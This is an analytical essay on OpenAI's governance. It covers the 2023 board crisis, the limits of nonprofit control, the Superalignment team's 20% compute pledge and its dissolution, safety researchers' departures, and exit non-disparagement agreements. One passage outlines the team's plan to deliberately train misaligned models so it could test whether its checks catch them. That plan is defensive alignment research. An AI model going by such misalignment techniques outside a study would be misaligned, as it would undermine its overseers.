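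Ord told Wired that if the board really was "fundamentally powerless", exposing this was probably a good thing. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch took a similar view, and Mowshowitz agreed with him that directors who can no longer supervise a chief executive should stop giving the world the impression that they can.

Rob Bensinger, another AI-risk writer, gave the best answer to Ord, who he thought was reading too much into one case. Bensinger said the case showed only that OpenAI's staff trusted Altman enough to resist a decision made without good supporting arguments. Whether they would have accepted good arguments was "untested". An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon made a similar point as a general rule, saying that the board has a "red button" but also has to show people how pressing it would help humanity. Mowshowitz predicted that if the new directors investigated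 Altman and fired him again, they would handle it very differently and probably get a very different result, but they never fired him again.

Later evidence counts somewhat against Bensinger's view. Murati knew the charges in detail and still worked to bring Altman back. The charges also became public in stages from 2024, and Altman was still chief executive when Sutskever repeated them in court in 2026. This second point is weaker than it looks, because the employees who read the charges later had few senior people to rally around. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* notes that by spring 2025, Murati and all but one of the directors who had voted against Altman were gone.

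Even if Bensinger is right, the board could dismiss Altman only if the staff agreed, and Altman had not mentioned this staff veto to Bloomberg. Roon thinks the staff should have it, and in most charities it would do no harm. But OpenAI's founders wanted a board that could block a decision even when everyone else at the company stood to gain from it. Employees with valuable equity would be hardest to persuade in that situation, however well the directors explained themselves.

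### Where the board's power came from

Gwern argued that Altman had given OpenAI's directors whatever power they had over him. The argument appeared in a comment on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about AI. Many people had asked how the directors could have let Altman take over OpenAI. Gwern thought they had the question backwards and should ask how the directors had come to have any power over Altman at all.

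Altman co-founded OpenAI and was at one point one of its two directors. According to Gwern, he interviewed everyone the company hired, voted for every member of the board, and oversaw the creation of the capped-profit company, including the terms that put the board above investors. Those terms made it harder to raise money, and he could have set up the company without them. Gwern noted that Mozilla and Hershey also have charitable owners but operate much more like normal corporations. Altman also turned down equity he could easily have taken.

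Gwern thinks Altman was sincere when he gave OpenAI away at his own expense, and began to regret it only when it became worth tens of billions of dollars. The directors had good reason to believe him, because people who plan to seize control of an organisation do not usually start by giving it away. That would explain why they trusted him for so long. It would also explain why they were so weak when they stopped, because they were up against the man who had recruited the staff and negotiated with Microsoft. Gwern concluded that they could not have done much.

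No direct evidence supports this change of heart, and Gwern understated what Altman gained from the arrangement. Gwern dismissed public relations as a motive because the structure had brought OpenAI mostly confusion and bad press. But Altman had cited it to reassure the Senate in 2023, and Microsoft's president was still using it to reassure people a week before the firing. Another forum user described a "reputational trade", in which people worried about AI gave OpenAI credibility and some of their talent in return for influence. Even a founder who never meant to give up control could have found that trade attractive.

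Writers also argued about whether Altman knew whom he was giving power to. One remembered Sutskever in about 2018 as very excited about building AGI and not very interested in safety, while Gwern remembered him as worried about the dangers all along.

If Gwern's history is right, though, the pessimistic conclusion does not follow from it. One reply suggested that Altman may have wanted to restrain a future self he didn't trust. The directors could have helped him while he was still willing. They could have asked for stronger safeguards, taken advice from people who understood corporate politics, and adopted a policy allowing current and former employees to criticise OpenAI. The public might then have known why a group of researchers left to found Anthropic.

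Gwern also counted several points after 2018 when directors worried about AI had a majority of the board or close to it. The count depends on guesses about people's loyalties, some of which others in the discussion disputed. Still, directors with a friendly founder and almost enough votes are well placed to strengthen a board. On that reading, the directors made their worst mistakes years before November 2023.

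### Whether one careful company could have slowed AI

Eric Levitz wrote about OpenAI for New York magazine as a political commentator. He thinks the fear of AI wiping out humanity owes more to science fiction than to research. He also doubted that language models would lead to AGI soon, a doubt that now looks mistaken. But his case against OpenAI's founding plan depends on neither opinion, and AI-risk writers have good reason to take it seriously.

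Levitz argued that a company that needs billions of dollars to do its basic work will end up deferring to whoever provides them, no matter what its legal documents say. He understood OpenAI's plan as a bet that it could get far enough ahead to have time to make AI safe before less careful companies caught up, and he thought competition undermined this plan. Once everyone understood what language models could do, every large technology company had a reason to spend heavily on them. Any company whose board held it back would then lose the race, and AI would arrive just as quickly without it. He thought only governments could control the pace, and since governments also compete, they would need treaties among the major powers.

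Ord, who takes extinction risk very seriously, shared some of this worry. He told Guest and Meaker that, with Amazon and Meta investing more in AI, it was "now a race between some of the biggest companies in the world". Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank in Brussels, said, "Governments are the only ones who can say no to investors."

The events of the five days supported the argument about money but did not test the argument about competition, because nobody tried to slow OpenAI down. Levitz thought a split between safety-minded directors and profit-minded executives had almost certainly led to the firing. But Toner wrote when she resigned that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", and WilmerHale's findings support her.

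A defender of the founders could also say that Levitz attributes to them a more ambitious plan than they had. In its Charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, and it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The founders needed one leading laboratory that could behave well at a decisive moment, which is a much smaller goal than controlling the whole industry.

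This answer works only if the rival that gets there first is also careful. It doesn't address the cost of staying near the front, which made OpenAI need Microsoft. Levitz is therefore right that a charity could not have protected the world from other companies' AI. But a board might still be able to govern the charity's own AI, for example by refusing to release a particular model, even if that didn't slow anyone else.

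### Yudkowsky and the older objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, had criticised OpenAI since its founding, at first for its openness. He described Elon Musk's original plan as "AGI is summoning a demon, so let's make sure everyone has one", according to Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023). OpenAI gave up on sharing everything years before it fired Altman, so the firing was not evidence for or against this complaint.

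Yudkowsky's remarks during the crisis were about people. When the board promoted Murati, he wrote that he was "tentatively 8.5% more cheerful about OpenAI going forward". Castor and Gerard quoted the post in *Pivot to AI* to mock it. After Altman's return, Yudkowsky proposed Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, for the new board because he thought Graham had a good chance of working out the truth when it mattered. Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that Altman would be able to steer Graham. Yudkowsky may have thought the board could still make a difference, since he proposed a director for it.

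### Whether a better-run firing would have held

Almost nobody defended how the directors handled the firing. Mowshowitz thought they had good reasons to fire Altman but botched it. If he is right about both, the founding design may have failed only because these four people used it badly. That depends on what would have happened if they had handled the firing better, and people at the time suggested several ways they could have.

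The four directors could have filled the board's empty seats with allies before dealing with Altman. The objection was that Altman would have seen the appointments as an attack and responded while he was still in charge.

More directors would not have changed the vote count after the firing, either. Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so even after Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner outvoted him three to one, not three to three as one LessWrong reader thought. But the board lacked the standing to make anyone listen, and a former chief executive or a retired judge might have helped with that. David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College Business School who has sat on several technology company boards, told Guest and Meaker that OpenAI's scale had "clearly outstripped" its directors' ability to oversee it, which is another reason to want more of them.

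**Confronting Altman in front of the whole board.** One reader suggested that the four directors could have called a meeting of all six, said they were thinking of removing Altman, and asked him to respond. The reader supposed they had been afraid he would change one of their minds, and asked whether anyone should make such a large decision if they were that unsure of it. Someone replied that the directors were in effect playing a game against a far better persuader, and that refusing to talk is a sensible way to avoid losing such a game. Sutskever's reasons for keeping his memo from Altman fit this reply.

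The secrecy gained the directors very little. A meeting would have required 48 hours' notice under the 2016 bylaws, and Altman would surely have spent that time on the phone, but he did the same after the firing, starting on Friday afternoon, and won. A hearing would have exposed the weak points in Sutskever's memo while the directors could still check them, and nobody could have complained that they condemned Altman without hearing him. Altman might also have persuaded Sutskever and kept his job, and then nobody outside would have learned that the board was weak.

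The employees' letter complained that the directors had never provided written evidence, despite many requests, although the directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever. Mowshowitz gave a good explanation for their silence: they had no single damning incident, and people given ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest. Publishing the memo as it stood would probably have gone badly for this reason, because parts of it were second-hand stories that Sutskever had not checked.

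An independent investigation would have solved much of this problem if it had come before the firing. Emmett Shear promised to hire an investigator within 30 days when he took over as interim chief executive, according to Fortune (2023). If the directors had commissioned an investigation in October, they might have had a document to show employees and Microsoft. Satya Nadella's anger, at least in public, was partly about not being told. Guest and Meaker quote him as vowing that Monday that Microsoft would never again be "surprised like this".

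These improvements could have reduced the number of people who signed the letter, though they would not have changed who owned the computers or how much employees' shares were worth. Many people signed because others had. Mowshowitz recorded 505 names when the letter appeared on Monday, and there were more than 700 by the end of the day. Some people, like Sutskever and Campbell, signed because they feared OpenAI would collapse or move to Microsoft. If the directors had persuaded even a third of the staff to wait, the rest would have had less reason to expect a collapse.

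Altman wrote on his return that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone had chosen to carry on. One of his readers replied that it was just something polite that bosses say. The reader is probably right about Altman's motives, but the executives he was praising had run large parts of the company for years, and at least one of them could probably have kept it going for a few months.

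Better planning might have saved the board's decision to fire Altman, but it would have needed to go very well. A safeguard that works only when its users make no serious mistakes is weak, and part-time directors of a charity will usually have less practice at fighting for control than a company's founder.

### Where the employees' leverage came from

Semafor said investor pressure overcame OpenAI's guardrails. Fortune (2023) credited "the threat of a brain drain", which Nadella made credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune's explanation is more accurate, because investors had no vote and Altman owned no shares, so his strongest leverage was the number of people who said they would leave with him.

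If any laboratory of this kind gives its staff that power, then the original charity had the same weakness and nonprofit control was in trouble from the start. This argument has some merit. The Wired writer Steven Levy describes the 2015 plan as gathering a fairly small number of the world's best AI scientists. Such scientists are hard to replace whoever employs them, and Google would gladly have hired them in 2015 too.

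But researchers who leave one by one do not have a veto. Dario Amodei and several colleagues were among OpenAI's most important researchers. They left from 2020 onwards and founded Anthropic, but Altman stayed in charge.

By 2023, the 2019 arrangement had given employees a shared reason to act, the share sale, and a company they could all move to, Microsoft. The original charity could have lost its best people over a year or two, but nobody could plausibly have threatened to move nearly all of them in a weekend.

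Gwern's comment suggests why nobody had planned for this. In 2018 and 2019 OpenAI was running out of money, and its founders would have thought it absurd that the company might be worth $90 billion within a few years. They had worried about directors who owned equity, but they do not seem to have asked what would happen if ordinary employees each held stakes worth $10 million or more.

OpenAI might never have attracted or kept the staff it needed to stay at the front of the field without issuing equity. Many employees also felt loyal to Altman, which had nothing to do with the legal structure. But OpenAI could have kept a charity in control while changing how it paid staff and bought computing power. For instance, it could have made pay depend less on the next share sale, or divided its computing between two suppliers instead of relying on a single large partner.

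### Employees against OpenAI's president in 2026

In 2023 employees used their leverage to bring back OpenAI's leaders. In a 2026 dispute they used it against one of those leaders, Greg Brockman, in favour of stricter AI regulation. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that campaigns against candidates who want tighter rules for AI, and had given half the money by the spring.

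One OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff had raised concerns about this with the company's global affairs team and pressed its head, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting in May (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On June 1 the company published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival group, Guardrails Alliance. By October 1 Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

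*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal messages, credits the staff. The order of events at least partly supports this. But Brockman also faced criticism from outside the company, and *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes the reversal more generally to "intense backlash". The concession was also fairly small. Brockman withheld a personal donation, but the super PAC had already received the first $25 million, and the wider Leading the Future network had announced more than $100 million in backing. OpenAI did not have to delay a product or forgo any revenue.

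At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so those worried about safety are not a tiny group. But signing a petition is much less risky than threatening to resign, and no company has offered jobs to all 394, as Microsoft did for Altman's supporters in 2023.

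## The end of the Superalignment team in May 2024

Sutskever gave up his board seat in November 2023 but remained employed by OpenAI for another six months, nominally co-leading the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Critics took this as proof that OpenAI had stopped caring about its mission. Much of their case concerns computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised ten months earlier. Another question is whether the charity's board could have made the company keep that promise.

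### What the team was for

Leike and Sutskever explained the plan in OpenAI's post *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023). They thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could even cause human extinction. Getting an AI system to do what people intend is called alignment. Companies were aligning chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, a method Leike had helped invent. This method works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody could reliably do that for a system far smarter than themselves.

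The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining work. Leike thought that people alive today might never solve the full alignment problem themselves, but that aligning the next generation of models was much easier.

The team planned to build this automated researcher in three steps. It would train the model with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate work that people found hard to judge. It would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years.

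All of this required a lot of computing power, both to run experiments on large models and to run the automated researcher afterwards.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to aligning superintelligence over four years. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not any computing power it bought later. People often remember it as a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and the law professor Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, describes it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

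This makes a large difference in an industry that grows so fast. One estimate at the time was that the computing used in AI training runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. OpenAI's total supply may not have grown at that rate, but if it did, the total after four years would be about 311 times the original amount (4.2⁴), and a fifth of the original amount would be about 0.06% of the new total.

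| Date | Total compute (July 2023 = 1) | 20% of the July 2023 amount as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 4.2 | 4.8% |
| July 2025 | 17.6 | 1.1% |
| July 2026 | 74.1 | 0.27% |
| July 2027 | 311 | 0.06% |

Much slower growth would make the effect smaller, but still large. If the total only doubled each year, the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of it by July 2027.

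The table may be unfair to OpenAI because "secured" could include computing power that the company had ordered but did not yet have. Some readers took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI then expected to have over the four years. In that case, the starting amount was larger than the computing power OpenAI had running in July 2023.

People who follow AI safety disagreed about how generous the pledge was. Leike said at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Zack Stein-Perlman, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, expected it to be "quite little in 2027" and didn't understand why people thought it was a big commitment. Either could be right, depending on when the team received the computing power. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 supply would have been a huge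 resource that year for a team of about 20 people.

The team never found out when it would get the promised computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said OpenAI had no clear way of calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Leaving it all to the end would have been easiest for OpenAI, since by then the same amount of computing would be a much smaller part of its supply. But it would have been nearly useless to researchers who were supposed to solve the problem by the end of that fourth year.

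The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. But computing power that arrived only in the last few months would be too late to support four years of research.

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's regular share was far below that level. Researchers with a new project could also request extra capacity between budget meetings, called "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Mowshowitz quotes a similar TechCrunch report, in which a team member said that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

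In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after the board tried to fire Altman, while another said the team had been short from the beginning, when Sutskever was still a director. Both accounts can be true, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, and his absence would have made an existing shortage worse.

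The refusals may have happened because every team at OpenAI wanted more chips and this one had no product to sell. Revenge by Altman is too simple an explanation. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed the refusals on to the team, and Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions, according to Kahn's sources. She had supplied most of Sutskever's evidence against Altman.

These sources were anonymous, and most research teams think their budget is too small. But the sources were in a good position to know what the team received, and Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

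### Two resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He had not returned to work since Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely.

In a warm farewell message, Sutskever said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Few people who remembered Altman's firing the previous November would have taken the message entirely at face value, and OpenAI's exit contracts discouraged criticism. But Sutskever did not publicly say he was resigning over safety.

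Leike first announced his departure with just the words "I resigned." At that time, John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, seemed to be taking over the team, according to the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

On Friday, May 17, Leike explained himself in a series of posts, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time until he reached a breaking point. In recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...".

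This complaint was broader than the one about chips. Leike did not mention the 20% pledge or name any executive. He also praised his colleagues and told those who stayed that they could change the culture, which suggests he did not think OpenAI could not be fixed. But he had run the company's alignment work for about three years, so he knew far more about its priorities than any outside critic.

Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research, according to Goldman (2024). The company moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

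Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On May 18, he and Brockman posted a longer reply, in which they cited OpenAI's calls for international governance of AGI, its work on releasing GPT-4 safely, and its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. They expected future systems to need new kinds of safety work, and said it would be fine if this delayed some releases. They did not mention computing power, the pledge or the team they had just closed. Mowshowitz found no new information in the reply.

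Kahn read Altman and Brockman's reply as favouring tests of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That preference is reasonable, since nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But it doesn't by itself explain closing the Superalignment team, which had also planned to study many of these problems on existing models. The journalist Timothy Lee, who isn't worried about extinction from AI, wanted to know whether Altman had changed his mind about the danger or just thought the team had the wrong approach. The reply does not make this clear.

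Some readers of the LessWrong post decided that the team had been "safety-washing", or safety work done for show, all along. Another reader thought OpenAI contained competing factions, with Sutskever's side wanting the team and Altman's side tolerating it or liking the publicity. This reader argued that if OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it would have spent the money on lobbying and marketing, because most policymakers had never heard of Superalignment. The first group replied that the existence of factions made no difference if the one with power only cared about appearances.

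The factional explanation seems better because it accounts for why OpenAI's chief scientist made superalignment his main research and why the team lost influence when he stopped coming to work. It also implies that the team depended on one man's standing in the company, which is a poor basis for a four-year project.

### The other departures

Sutskever's and Leike's departures were part of a longer series. The table, drawn mostly from Mowshowitz's account, lists the best-known departures from February to August 2024 and what each person said at the time.

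| Month | Person | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders, Superalignment | "No comment" |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, Superalignment | OpenAI fired them for allegedly leaking information |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| April | Cullen O'Keefe, policy and legal | A new job at the Institute for Law & AI |
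| May | Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment | A personal project |
| May | Jan Leike, Superalignment | Disagreed with OpenAI's priorities |
| August | John Schulman, co-founder | Joined Anthropic |

Of the people in the table, only Kokotajlo and Leike gave a criticism of OpenAI as their reason for leaving. But Salib treats several of these departures, taken together, as a warning. He argues that because OpenAI had the best models to study and enormous resources, people who sincerely feared AI would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. He finds it implausible that the team had simply become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike were skilled enough to move to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

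His argument fits Leike, who gave roughly that reason, but it fits O'Keefe, whom Salib also counts, poorly, because a lawyer can reasonably think an independent institute is a better place to work on AI policy. A researcher might also leave because a rival had become a better place to do the same work, even if OpenAI still supported it somewhat.

Kokotajlo estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024, a loss of nearly half within months. Besides Schulman, those who had left included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Collin Burns, the lead author of the team's December 2023 paper.

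"It's not been like a coordinated thing," Kokotajlo told Goldman. He thought people were "individually giving up", but admitted he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He had left in April himself, so he was counting from outside the company. His figure covers people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI and excludes the staff who kept OpenAI's current products safe. Some former Superalignment researchers were still doing similar work on other teams.

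It is hard to say how unusual the loss of 14 people was without a figure for ordinary turnover at OpenAI. AI researchers change jobs often, and rivals were eager to hire them. But the team had lost both its leaders and the man who seemed likely to succeed them, which would hurt any research group. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

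### Miles Brundage

The next well-known departure was much friendlier. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving. As senior adviser on "AGI readiness", he had advised the executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could publish.

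Brundage's own account, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is milder. He thought it reasonable for a company to review its employees' research and had helped write OpenAI's rules on it, but "the constraints have become too much" for him. OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased and more believable when he urged governments to hurry, since people tend to dismiss such warnings from AI companies as hype. He had already done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI.

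In the most quoted sentence of his post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Critics often use it as an accusation, but he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready in time. He recommended working at OpenAI and called recent additions to its board "steps in the right direction". OpenAI offered to help fund his next project, though he had not decided whether to accept.

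In a parting message, Brundage mentioned a feeling inside OpenAI that "speaking up has big costs", according to Business Insider. Kokotajlo had likewise described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI. When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his team, moving its economists under the new chief economist and the others to different groups. It was the second time in six months that OpenAI had lost the leader of a team working on AGI risk and closed the team.

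### What the board could have done

OpenAI's founding documents did not require a Superalignment team. The company's managers created the team in 2023, promised it computing power, and closed it less than a year later. The closure therefore can't show that the founders' legal design was broken, though it does show something about how the board used its authority, because the promise concerned the central risk the charity existed to manage.

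Salib notes that, besides firing the chief executive, the board could declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, which would end Microsoft's right to use the company's technology. Neither is a sensible response to a dispute over chips. But the board also had a parent organisation's ordinary authority over its subsidiary. The directors could have passed a resolution defining the 20% and setting a deadline for it, requested quarterly figures, and had Leike report to them directly.

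Enforcing the promise of computing capacity would have been much easier than firing Altman. The directors had struggled to establish whether he was honest with them, but a company can count the hours its chips spend on a project. Employees would not have had to choose between their boss and the board, and Microsoft would have had little reason to offer them all jobs. Executives would surely have complained about giving up capacity that could serve paying customers, but they had made the promise themselves, in public, to attract researchers.

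It is unknown whether the directors tried any of this. Kahn's report describes executives turning down requests and does not mention the board stepping in, but directors could have raised the matter privately. Until November 2023 they had an excellent source of information in Sutskever, who was also on the board, and their response to his memo on Altman showed that they listened to him. Yet the safety incidents they later described concerned reviews of new models, not the team's computing.

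After Sutskever lost his seat, nobody from the Superalignment team was on the board. Brundage still advised the new directors, and wrote that he had told them and the executives what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He did not say whether computing power was one of the gaps. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, but only after closing the team.

In a US Senate letter (2024) of July 22, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing on "research on AI safety", and what percentage it was spending if not. They misstated the pledge in OpenAI's favour, since it was for the alignment of superintelligence, a much narrower category than safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, according to NDTV, and Altman posted on August 1 that the 20% was for "safety efforts across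 the entire company".

OpenAI had some basis for saying that the computing power was never meant for one team. In 2023 it had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". But in the same post, it promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the pledge while giving superintelligence research very little. It gave the senators no figures they could use to check this.

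In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That figure is the cost of monitoring its AI systems, whereas the earlier 20% pledge was for research into controlling future ones. Still, it suggests that OpenAI can accept large computing costs for safety when its managers consider the need urgent.

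The senators could only ask for numbers, but the board could have ordered managers to produce them. If the directors gave that order in early 2024 and the executives ignored it, nonprofit control was too weak to enforce even a modest promise the company had made voluntarily. If the directors never gave the order, they failed to use an authority that would probably have been enough.

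## Exit agreements and the public statements of departing researchers

Most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in early 2024 did so without publicly criticising it. On May 17, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper reported one likely reason for their silence in Vox. OpenAI had been making departing employees give up either the equity they had already earned or the freedom ever to criticise the company. Willison (2024) reposted the key passage the same day. For about five years, outsiders had been judging OpenAI with very little information from insiders.

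### How the contracts worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of the capped-profit company's profits. Many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries. The units vested over time, meaning that employees gradually came to own them, and people in Silicon Valley usually think of vested equity as being as safe as salary they have already received. At OpenAI it was much less safe:

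1. On joining, employees signed papers under which anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release". If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested ones. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, and nobody Piper spoke to had given this line much thought.
2. On leaving, they received the release itself, a long contract that included a non-disparagement agreement. By signing, they promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public information. Telling a friend that the company's latest paper was poor could have broken the promise.
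3. They also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed.
4. The deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Piper examined, the papers expired after a week.
5. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose units that were probably worth millions of dollars.
6. Signing did not end the pressure. Former employees could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI organised, and the company could exclude them.

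Secrecy helped keep the exit agreements in use. Employees learned the real terms only when they left, and after signing they could not warn their remaining colleagues. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by AI-risk writers, reports that hundreds of former employees were affected and that many current employees did not know this was happening.

A court might well have refused to enforce the promise never to criticize OpenAI. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something new. Companies often pay departing employees to sign similar agreements, but OpenAI offered only what its employees had already earned. A lifelong ban on criticism is also unusually broad. But a former employee would have had to risk most of their savings in a lawsuit against OpenAI to find out whether the promise was enforceable.

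Piper found no similar policy at the other leading AI laboratories, and TikTok was the only other large company she found doing much the same. One AI-risk writer later claimed, citing private information, that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements, though apparently without threatening their vested equity. If so, OpenAI was not the only AI laboratory to seek such agreements, but it was unusual in threatening to take equity that employees thought they already owned.

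OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to an extract from Piper's second article that Hasnain posted. Employees first received equity that year, so the original charity could not have used this threat. But the 2019 arrangement did not require managers to use equity this way, and the board could have forbidden it without upsetting any investor.

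### Altman's apology and the signatures

In his May 18 reply, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said it should never have been there. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he added.

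The threat to take departing employees' equity could have worked even if OpenAI never took any, because OpenAI had no need to carry it out while people kept signing. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (reprinted in Fortune, 2024).

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to assess. On May 22 Piper published a second article, based on leaked company documents. One was a separation letter with a plainly worded requirement that a departing employee sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Kwon and the company's vice president of people had signed it. Altman had signed documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that he had known.

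The documents are worse for Kwon than for Altman. Kwon had told staff that "the team" noticed the problem only about a month before, but he had signed a letter that stated the condition openly. Altman's signature shows that he approved the power to cancel equity, but not that he knew how his staff were using it. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. At least one former employee is convinced that he did know. Todor Markov, who now works at Anthropic, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about it, as Fortune (2025) reported. If Altman was telling the truth, he failed for five years to notice what his company was asking of nearly everyone who left.

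Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances. It also began emailing former employees to release them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Readers on LessWrong noticed that this was hard to check, because OpenAI had not said that everyone would get the email, and anyone who didn't get it was still forbidden to say so.

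*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way around this, borrowed from internet companies that might receive secret government demands for customer data. Some of these companies post a notice saying they have never received such a demand and take it down if one arrives, so customers can infer that it has. Former OpenAI employees who were free to speak could likewise say so, and readers could wonder whether the rest were still bound. At the time of the post, few had publicly confirmed their release.

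The release let former employees criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret. As a result, a person who called the company reckless often could not describe the incident that had convinced them.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, seems to have been the first person to refuse to sign the agreement. Refusing put his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

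Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but he told Vox that it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen". He said he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

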